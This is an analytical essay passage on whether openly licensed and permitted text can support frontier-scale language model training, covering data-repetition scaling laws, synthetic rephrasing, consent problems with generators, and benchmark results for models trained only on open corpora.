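Open text and collective licences could plausibly supply 3 to 8 trillion tokens, while a 10^26-operation run needs about 18 trillion. A developer could reach 18 trillion by training on the same text several times or by having a model write more. Repetition makes up for a good deal of the shortfall, at least in the small models on which researchers have measured it, which counts against the sceptics' sixth premise that neither method can make up for a small corpus. Generated text helps too, but nearly everyone who uses it relies on models trained without permission.

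### What the standard law assumes

The Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, estimates a model's loss (*L*) as a minimum loss (*E*) plus a penalty for too few parameters (*N*) and another for too few training tokens (*D*). DeepMind's researchers fitted the constants to their own training runs in 2022 and put *E* at 1.69. With their constants, a model with 0.9 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens has a parameter penalty of about 0.04 and a token penalty of about 0.08, so its predicted loss is about 1.81.

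If the developer stopped after 3.3 trillion tokens, the third term would rise by 0.05, to about 0.13. The formula predicts a similar loss of quality from cutting the computation of a well-balanced run tenfold, so the increase matters even though it is small beside 1.81. The formula's constants come from much smaller runs, so these figures are only a guide to proportions.

The law assumes that every token is new. If repeated tokens counted in full, a developer could shrink the third term almost to zero by training on a single novel trillions of times, but in practice the model would memorise the novel and be useless for anything else. Studies of repetition therefore try to measure how much a repeated token counts compared with a new one.

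### How much a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of repeating training data. The researchers trained about 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

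To fit such results, they replaced *D* in the law with a smaller, "effective" number of tokens. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and *r* is the number of epochs after the first, the effective number is:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−r/15))

Four epochs (*r* = 3) are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, so four became a common rule of thumb for how many epochs a developer can train on the same text with little loss. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition can make the text worth more than 16 times *U*.

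Lovelace and colleagues object that under this formula the benefit of repetition can level off but never reverse, whereas real models get worse if training goes on too long. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens in full in the third term, then adds a penalty for overfitting:

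L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × r × N/U

*P* is a constant fitted to the runs. The penalty grows with each repeat and with model size, because larger models can memorise more, and it shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. This version also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula did.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula in advance. Suppose a model trained for four epochs on 1 billion tokens performs as well as one trained for one epoch on 2.5 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 1.5 billion fresh ones, so each was worth half a fresh token. Chai and Xiong made this comparison for models with 23 million to 361 million parameters over 1 to 16 epochs. In separate experiments, they trained models with up to 2 billion parameters and ran some for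 64 epochs.

They found that tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. Value then fell with further repetition, and repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after roughly this many epochs:

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

The one-half figure is an average over all the repeats, so the last epoch is worth less than that. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked did worse than a run with a single epoch on the same text, which confirms Lovelace and colleagues' objection.

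### Where the studies disagree

When unique text is fixed, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using most extra computation for more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond a certain point it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. They tested this by training models with the size and number of epochs given by each group's scaling law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues' law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a lower loss, about 2.88 against 2.96.

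The disagreement largely comes from the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues took theirs from DeepMind's runs, which used different software and a different tokenizer. These constants explain only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, they explained 99% of the variation, and the two analyses led to the same recommendations.

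Chai and Xiong resolve another apparent conflict, over whether large models tolerate less repetition than small ones. They found that it depends on how much unique text a model has per parameter. When they gave every model the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, about four epochs of web text was best at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A frontier developer training a model with 0.9 trillion parameters on 3.3 trillion unique tokens would have 3.6 unique tokens per parameter, so the model's size alone need not rule out repetition.

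Chai and Xiong also predict that loss stops improving at about the point where repeated text is worth half as much as new text. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, larger models could reduce loss further. Chai and Xiong accept that such gains may exist for models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, which they did not test.

### A frontier run on 3.3 trillion unique tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's rule gives 2.7 × 20^0.24, or about 5.5 epochs. A 10^26-operation run, which processes about 18 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3.3 trillion unique tokens (18 ÷ 5.5). The other 14.7 trillion would be repeats worth half as much, so the run would be equivalent to training on about 11 trillion unique tokens (3.3 + 14.7 ÷ 2).

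With DeepMind's constants, training on 11 trillion fresh tokens instead of 18 trillion raises the loss by about 0.01, roughly as much as halving the computation of a balanced run would. That increase matters, but training on the 3.3 trillion tokens only once would raise the loss far more.

Today's open corpora contain about 3.2 trillion tokens when merged, almost exactly the amount in the example. The table applies the same calculation to the larger permitted corpora estimated earlier. The values for two and three epochs interpolate between Chai and Xiong's second-epoch and half-value results.

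| Permitted corpus | Unique tokens (trillions) | Epochs to reach 18 trillion | Worth in fresh tokens, Chai and Xiong (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text | 3.2 | 5.6 | 11 | 16 |
| Open text and voluntary licences | 6.1 | 3.0 | 15 | 17 |
| Open text and extended licences | 8.3 | 2.2 | 17 | 18 |

The two methods' results differ most for the smallest corpus and hardly at all for the largest, because every study finds the first repeat nearly as good as fresh text. If the estimates of permitted text are right, a developer with voluntary licences would lose fairly little by repeating the corpus for a 10^26-operation run, so the sixth premise is wrong at that scale.

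However, the largest model behind the rule had only 361 million parameters, and the frontier model in the example has about 2,500 times as many. Even the 8.7-billion-parameter models in the 2023 study were about a hundred times smaller than the frontier model. Chai and Xiong also used no weight decay, a technique that reduces overfitting, so their rule may be too pessimistic for developers who use it. But they measured the half-value point at four to five epochs for runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than the rule predicts. At 4.5 epochs, the developer would need 4 trillion unique tokens.

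The quality of the open text matters more than any of this. Filtering reduced the Common Pile to about a quarter of its original tokens. If it did the same to all 3.2 trillion tokens of open text, only 0.8 trillion would remain, and a developer would have to repeat them more than 22 times. Adding 2.9 trillion tokens from voluntary licences would reduce that to about five epochs, so licensing could determine whether repetition works.

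Code, which makes up much of the open text, also benefits less from repetition than prose does. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong found that 12 epochs of web text still beat one, whereas 12 epochs of code were worse than one. They attribute the difference to code being more predictable. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into scarce web text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved no code.

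By one guess, the largest training run of 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A run of that size would train on 71 trillion tokens, or about 13 trillion unique tokens at 5.5 epochs. The optimistic estimate for extended licences in every rich country is only 10.7 trillion. Repetition might therefore let a developer with only permitted text stay close to this year's typical frontier runs, but not to next year's largest.

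Repeating text also makes a model more likely to memorise passages, which developers normally try to prevent by removing duplicates. A publisher that agrees to training but limits verbatim output, as HarperCollins did, might reasonably ask how many times the developer will repeat its books.

### Getting more from the same text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Patterns that recur across many documents keep pushing the relevant parameters back up, while details that appear in a single document tend to fade. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Larger models eventually got worse at the usual value but kept improving with stronger weight decay.

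Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, it lowered the best loss from about 3.14 to 3.01. But strong weight decay gives slightly worse results when training for a single epoch, so it helps only when the text is repeated enough to make up for that. In their experiments, this took 130 to 170 times as much computation as the 20-to-1 ratio would assign to the text. The 3.3-trillion-token example uses only about 30 times as much, so a frontier developer might do better with a milder setting. However, the multiple was lower for the larger of the two corpora, and nobody knows what it would be for trillions of tokens.

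Combining models also helps. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and reading order, and averaged their predictions. The average is better than any single model because each learns somewhat different things. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that this multiple would reach at most 5.17 with infinitely many, infinitely large models.

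Running five models for every answer would take a lot of computation. The researchers therefore had a group of eight smaller models generate text, then trained a single model, one eighth of the group's total size, on that text and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the group's improvement.

By the usual count, training the five models that produced these gains took more than 5,000 times the operations that the 20-to-1 ratio assigns to 200 million tokens. Doing the same with 3.3 trillion unique tokens would take nearly 200 times the computation of a 10^26-operation run. A frontier developer could supply only a small part of that, so the fivefold figure is a poor guide to what licensed text could yield today.

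A developer can also repeat only the scarce material and mix it with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In most of their examples, they mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English. The best results on German came from repeating the German text as many as 15 to 20 times, far more than works when all the text is repeated. The steady supply of new English kept the models from overfitting.

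Repetition suits small licensed collections. The 12 billion tokens of Norwegian newspapers, repeated 15 times, would fill only 1% of an 18-trillion-token run. The Comma developers repeated their best openly licensed sources in a similar way. But the method needs plenty of other text, and a permission-only developer needs permission for that text too. Repetition can make the most of a scarce kind of writing, but it does not enlarge the corpus as a whole.

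Sedova and colleagues also found that adding lower-quality text can work better than repeating the best text more often. In one experiment, training on the top 10% of web pages by quality eventually gave better results than training on the top 1%, because the smaller set had to be repeated too often. A developer should therefore be wary of licensing only the most prestigious books and repeating them.

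Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it.

### Diffusion models

Another approach changes the training task. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, using the text on both sides. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task.

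In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models and 100 diffusion models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at around 50 epochs and the diffusion models at around 500. They found that diffusion models could repeat text for up to 100 epochs with almost no loss of value. The diffusion models overtook the ordinary ones when text was scarce and computation plentiful.

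Much of this advantage came from giving the ordinary models too little weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two models perform roughly equally with strong weight decay.

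Xu and colleagues then borrowed the useful part of diffusion by training ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with some of the input tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Each training step takes more computation, but the finished model runs in the usual way.

### Rephrased and generated text

In rephrasing, a developer trains a model on a page once and then on four rewritten versions, instead of on the same page five times. A second model, the generator, writes these versions. It might turn a scraped page into an encyclopaedia entry, or a sentence about the history of a forecasting method into a question and answer. The facts stay the same but the wording changes, so the model being trained gains less by memorising particular sentences.

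*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much generated text adds to a carefully tuned model that already used strong weight decay. The training data was 200 million tokens of web text, with each document rewritten by a generator up to 32 times. Adding simple rephrasings worked as well as having 1.48 times as much original text, and the benefit had levelled off by 32 rewrites. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64 times, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times.

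Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. They gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the 20-to-1 ratio calls for. They trained their generators to write well, stay faithful to the source and concentrate on what the main model had not yet learned. Training with the generated text matched training on 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as simple repetition did. The two larger models did slightly better than models trained on fresh human text of the same total length.

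The two studies probably differ because they measured success differently. Kim and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages. Yu and Xiong averaged the scores on nine sets of test questions, and their generator turned many documents into questions and answers, which is useful practice for such tests. For general ability, the 1.5 to 1.8 range is a safer guide. If it held at frontier scale, 6 trillion tokens of permitted text would be as useful for training as 9 to 11 trillion, before any further repetition.

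Developers already rephrase text on a large scale. About 6.5 trillion of the more than 8 trillion generated tokens prepared for Arcee's largest model were rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports another 486 billion tokens, produced after comparing prompts, generators and sources. Quality is hard to maintain at this scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which covers rephrasing for training runs of trillions of tokens, recommends starting from good documents and warns that the process can be extremely costly.

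Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, has trained models entirely on generated text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how its researchers and their partners turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning. They then trained three otherwise identical models with about 600 million parameters, one on the generated text, one on English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and one on educational PDFs. The model trained on generated text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than the other two, even after those had received extra training in how to answer. Generated text can therefore improve a small model much more than repetition alone.

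### The consent problem

The Pleias corpus starts from openly licensed articles, but the researchers expanded them with models trained on huge collections of text whose writers mostly never gave permission. They adapted Google's Gemma, used Alibaba's Qwen for arithmetic, and trained their tools on examples from a leading commercial model, which learned from the same kind of text.

Other studies have the same problem. Kim and colleagues generated text with Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used an early Mistral model. The human text in these experiments was also unlicensed, since the researchers were studying efficiency rather than consent. But a developer who applied their method to a fully licensed corpus would still bring in unlicensed writing through the generator.

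A developer might license a short biography of a novelist and use a generator to expand it. The generator may add facts from a longer biography that its own developer copied without permission. The longer biography's author never agreed to have her work help train the new model, and nobody could tell from the generated text that it had. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) describes this kind of practice as a way around consent. The paper focuses on personal data, but its argument also applies to copyright. The argument supports generating text from data whose owners properly consented.

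How much a generator passes on from its own training data depends on the task and on how closely developers check it. Yu and Xiong asked a small generator to turn documents into questions and answers. Before they trained it to be faithful, only 35% of its output was accurate and on topic, and 57% contained answers that were wrong or that the document did not support. Training raised the accurate share to 96%. A faithful paraphrase therefore brings in few outside facts. But the generator still learned its language skills from unlicensed text, so a writer who objects to any use of her work would have reason to object to this one.

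For generated text to meet a developer's claim of training only with permission, the owners of both the source documents and the generator's training text must have agreed. Without their agreement, the developer could still argue that the generated text infringes nobody's rights, because copyright does not protect facts or general writing skill. That may be correct in law, especially if a court decides that the generator's own training was lawful.

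Contracts can also restrict the use of generated text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the terms of most commercial models forbid customers to train competing models on the output, regardless of copyright law. Rephrasing licensed text may also need permission, because a rewritten chapter may count as an adaptation. CC BY allows adaptations, but a publisher's training licence might not, so a developer would need to negotiate for that right.

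### A generator trained only on permitted text

A developer could avoid the problem by training the generator on permitted text as well. It would pretrain a modest model on a corpus such as the Common Pile, built by Kandpal and colleagues, and use examples from paid writers to teach the model to follow instructions. That model would rewrite the licensed corpus, and the main model would train on both the originals and the rewrites.

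Training and running a text generator would take little computation. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Generating 10 trillion tokens with it takes about the same number, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is about 0.3% of a 10^26-operation run. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real share might be several times higher, but it would still be small.

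Everything else used in the process would need permission too. Yu and Xiong started with a generator already trained on the open web, and trained their faithfulness checker on 10,000 judgements from Google's Gemini. Hired readers could make that many judgements for a modest sum. Replacing the models that score writing quality would take more work.

The larger drawback is likely to be lower quality, because a generator trained on less data will write and reason less well. This may not matter much for rephrasing. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which increasing the generator's size beyond a certain point did not improve the rephrasings. *It's All Training* notes that this point can come at only about 3 billion parameters. A weak generator is a bigger problem for producing difficult mathematics or long chains of reasoning, where mistakes are harder to detect.

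Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments are the strongest evidence that an outside generator is unnecessary. The researchers trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and had it generate more text. A new model of the same size, trained on the original and generated text together, did much better than the first one without using any other data.

In their 2026 work, the same researchers point to an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved its recall of facts by training on its own rephrasings. They expect their larger gains to hold if the generator is trained on the same text as the main model. They did not test this because pretraining a capable enough generator from scratch was too expensive. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works with a permitted corpus of trillions of tokens.

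Such a generator also could not supply knowledge that the permitted corpus lacks. It could turn a licensed chemistry textbook into thousands of exercises, but it could not supply what amateur beekeepers tell each other on unlicensed forums. The Pleias models show a similar limit, even though they had help from outside generators. They matched or beat a Qwen model of similar size on some specialised tests, but fell well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, which their Wikipedia articles did not cover.

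## What models lose when trained only on permitted text

Training on the same text repeatedly can make up for some of the missing volume, but it cannot supply kinds of writing that a permitted corpus lacks. To measure the loss, some researchers have trained identical models separately on open text and on web text. Others have removed one kind of writing, such as newspapers, from an ordinary corpus. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results are a better guide to which skills suffer than to how much a frontier model would lose.

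### Open text against web text

Kandpal and colleagues first tested the Common Pile by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora and giving them multiple-choice questions. One corpus was their own Comma mixture, which is the filtered Common Pile with the most useful sources repeated and fewer patents. Three others were also open. The remaining three were the Pile, an older collection of 22 sources that includes pirated books; OSCAR, a lightly filtered set of web pages; and FineWeb, a carefully filtered one.

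ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. CommonsenseQA tests general common sense, and PIQA practical know-how, such as which tool suits a job. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The researchers' averages also include two other tests.

| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | Average |
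|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 50 | – |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 26.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Comma mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 31.5 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
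| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

The Comma mixture beat the other open corpora on every test. It tied with FineWeb on ARC and led it by 0.4 points on MMLU, though that lead means little because every MMLU score was close to guessing. It trailed FineWeb by about 8 points on HellaSwag and PIQA and by 4 on CommonsenseQA. The loss is mostly in everyday knowledge, which fits the scarcity of blogs, tutorials and hobby pages in the Common Pile. The mixture also contains some openly licensed question-and-answer datasets that could have given it an unfair advantage, but removing them lowered the average only from 40.8 to 40.0.

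A longer comparison was less favourable. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on 300 billion tokens from each corpus and averaged their scores on 11 tests. Models trained on the Comma mixture scored 50%, and those trained on the English part of Common Corpus scored 47%. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, scored 57%, and those trained on C4, an older and cruder web corpus, scored 55%. Comma also finished below the Pile, which it had beaten in the shorter comparison. The two teams used different tests and gave the models different numbers of worked examples, which may explain the reversal.

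A shortage of text is unlikely to be the main cause of the 7-point gap, because the filtered Common Pile contains 460 billion tokens, more than these models processed. The FineWeb-Edu model improved by only 3 points, to 60%, when trained on a trillion tokens. For models of this size, training on the wrong kinds of text lowers scores more than training on a third as much of the right kinds. That might not hold for a frontier model, which is trained on far fewer tokens per parameter and so benefits more from extra text.

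### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T on a trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. About a third of the training mixture was scientific papers, and 13% was code from public repositories. They also trained the tokenizer on open text. They compared each model with others of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, and used Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion, as an upper bound.

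| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 1 7B, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2 7B, 2 trillion | Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC (harder questions) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.4 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
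| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 67.5 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models slightly beat the Llama model with the same training budget. The smaller one also narrowly beat four other models from 2023, while the larger one came second to an early DeepSeek model, which averaged 58.8. But their lead over Llama depends on programming, where open text is plentiful. Without the two programming tests, Comma averages 58.9 against 59.9 for Llama 1, and 60.6 against 62.1 for Llama 2. Overall, Comma seems to match Llama, doing better on code and science and worse on everyday life.

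Repetition may have held back the larger training run. In the smaller run, Kandpal and colleagues repeated their best sources six times in the main stage and some of them twice more in a short final stage. They doubled these repetitions for the larger run, so the model trained on some sources 16 times. Based on the source sizes they report, it trained on at most about 360 billion distinct tokens, repeating each more than five times on average. Its score on the harder ARC questions fell by 7 points, while most other scores rose. They think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would do better. They also reran the smaller run with a different batch size and with the sources in a different order, and got similar results.

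These experiments show that a developer with only open text could have matched the small models of 2023 at an equal budget, but they do not establish parity with the models of 2026 at any size. Qwen3 8B, which is already more than a year old, beats Comma by 27 points on MMLU and solves more than twice as many HumanEval problems. Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens, with newer methods and different text, and nobody can tell from the published scores how much each contributed to its lead. Comma v0.1-2T took about 8 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^26 would use roughly 1,200 times as much computation. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the gaps between corpora widened as models grew from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is a reason to doubt that parity at a small scale would hold at larger ones.

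Larger models built with consent in mind have followed weaker rules. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers checked which sites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites from all their web text going back to 2013. Most developers are less strict, but the Apertus team still treated sites with no instructions for crawlers as usable. The model's performance is therefore evidence about the effect of honoring opt-outs, not of training only on text whose owners gave permission.

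### Reasoning and mathematics

Reasoning may be the easiest loss to repair, because developers can commission or generate exercises. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a 211-billion-token corpus that combines open text with worked mathematics problems, programming tasks and other instructions, many of them machine-written. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens from the corpus including repeats, solved 53% of the school word problems in GSM8K and 38% of the programming problems in MBPP. Under the same conditions, a model trained on the Comma mixture solved 6% and 22%, and models trained on five web corpora solved no more than 3% and 1%.

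The researchers then trained smaller runs of 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus missing. Without the instruction and mathematics text, the GSM8K score fell from 47% to 3%. Without the web pages, it fell only to 41%. So at this size, a model's ability to solve arithmetic problems depends far more on training on similar problems than on the amount of ordinary prose, which matters little.

Performance on everyday language did not improve in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report that their corpus overtook FineWeb-Edu on general tests, but Nezhurina and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found it slightly behind, at 56% to 57%. When they left out MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the two tests where instruction-like text helped most, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%.

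MixtureVitae is also not a permitted corpus in the sense used here, because it includes government web pages that the researchers justify as fair use and material that relies on the EU's text and data mining exception. Its machine-written exercises come from openly licensed models, but those licences do not cover the text the models were trained on. A developer using only permitted text would need to pay people to write the exercises or generate them with a model trained on permitted text.

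### News and recent events

Removing sites that opt out of AI crawling, and news sites more broadly, appears to have little effect on a model's general test scores. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by removing from FineWeb-Edu every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Those sites held 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without those sites. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. Removing a further 1,158 news sites, which held another 4% of the tokens, left the average at 42.6%.

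Scores did not drop on tests of political claims or of facts that change over time either. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites that republish or repeat the news. Filtering only reduced the share of documents that had a long passage in common with a *New York Times* article from 0.35% to 0.27%. This weakens the result as evidence about permission, because a developer who needed the newspaper's consent would have to find and delete the copies too. An opt-out rule also removes less than a tenth of a web corpus, whereas a permission rule removes nearly all of it.

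The models trained without the opted-out sites were worse at facts presented in tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead them. Fan and colleagues suspect that the second weakness comes from losing newspapers. Lawenda cites research in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If that pattern is general, honouring opt-outs makes the remaining news both scarcer and less reliable.

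On 1,000 factual questions drawn from *New York Times* articles, the model trained with the opted-out sites scored 28.9% and the one trained without them scored 27.5%. Chance could explain this 14-question difference. The model trained without those sites also reproduced slightly shorter passages of the articles word for word, which the publisher would see as an advantage.

These results don't measure knowledge of very recent events, because the models trained on several years of text in which the news had time to spread. A permission-only corpus would have little about the past few years beyond Wikipedia unless publishers sold licences. Every developer needs a search tool for this week's events, and licences like Yahoo's already cover search.

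### Books and specialist fields

Models know less about books that are missing from their training text, especially obscure ones. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in the Books3 collection. They showed each model a passage with a character's name blanked out and asked for the name. Books3 might contain books that are better known anyway, which would skew a direct comparison, so they estimated the effect of inclusion using the year of publication, which strongly affected whether a book got into Books3.

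Inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy, in relative terms, by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models. It had no effect on the smaller Llama model. The gains were larger for less popular books, which have fewer online reviews and summaries for models to learn from. The method assumes that publication year affects the score only through inclusion in Books3, which is debatable because people write more online about books from some years than from others.

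Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the test measures memorisation and is almost no guide to whether a model is good at summarising, drafting or translating. He is right that a 21% gain in recalling names does not imply an equal gain in overall ability, and the economists call the test narrow too. But knowing what happens in a little-known novel is a small but real ability that some readers want, and a model trained only on permitted text would lack it for most books of the past 90 years. The finding also matters for prices, because a publisher whose books nobody discusses online has something a developer cannot get elsewhere, though few customers may ask for it.

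Fan and colleagues found that excluding opted-out medical sites hurt performance in medicine only after long training. They trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites, then continued for 100 billion tokens with or without the medical ones. Including them raised the score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science claims. Repeating the experiment on a model with 90 billion tokens of earlier training produced no consistent gain. Specialist sources may therefore matter more for strong models than for weak ones, though two tests are thin evidence. Adding opted-out news or science and mathematics sites made no clear difference.

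Open-access publishing could fill part of the medical gap. The Common Pile's largest scientific source includes about 2.4 million openly licensed papers in medicine and 1.5 million in biology, but only about 37,000 in history, 31,000 in law and 27,000 in art. Court judgments make up for the shortage in law, but history and the arts depend much more on books that publishers still control. Licences from academic presses such as Cambridge would probably add the most in those fields.

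### Smaller languages

The best evidence on what licensed text adds for a language with few speakers comes from Norway. Before the newspaper agreement, de la Rosa and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, code, government reports and out-of-copyright books. The extended corpus added copyright-protected Norwegian books and newspapers, for a total of 82 billion words. Each model trained on about 256 billion tokens, or three passes over the base corpus and two over the extended one. The researchers then tested the models on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions about Norwegian idioms.

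The extended corpus improved scores by an average of 6.7%, but not all of that gain came from protected text. The researchers kept the balance between languages constant, so the extended corpus also gained about 16 billion words of other material, mostly in foreign languages. To separate the effects of each source, they trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one kind of protected text at a time.

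| Text added to the base model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

These models had about a sixth more training than the base model, so the extra steps may account for part of each gain. Training on fiction lowered the average score, although it made the models' writing more varied, and few of the tasks tested what novelists do well. A fee based on scores like these would pay novelists nothing, though it would pay journalists well. De la Rosa and colleagues say the field needs new tests of creative writing and plot.

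The benefit nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained on mostly English text. They could not tell whether the larger amount of training text made the Norwegian text less important or Mistral 7B had already trained on similar material, because its developer does not disclose the data. A developer limited to permitted text could not start from Mistral 7B, so the larger losses in the models trained from scratch are the relevant ones.

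For other languages, the amount of open text limits model size. At 20 tokens per parameter and without repeating any text, the 154 billion tokens in the German corpus that Gienapp and colleagues built are enough to train a model with about 8 billion parameters. The 0.46 billion tokens of Hindi in Common Corpus are enough for a model with 23 million parameters, which is far too small to be useful, although hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi.

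Developers would normally train on these languages together with English, and some ability carries over. Nezhurina and colleagues found that a model trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English web text matched or beat EuroLLM, a multilingual model of the same size trained on four times as many tokens, on translated exam questions in several languages. They warn that some non-English text may have slipped through the English filter. But the result suggests that a strong corpus of permitted English text would also help speakers of other languages, at least with general knowledge. It would help less with local history, law and idiom.

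### Images and music

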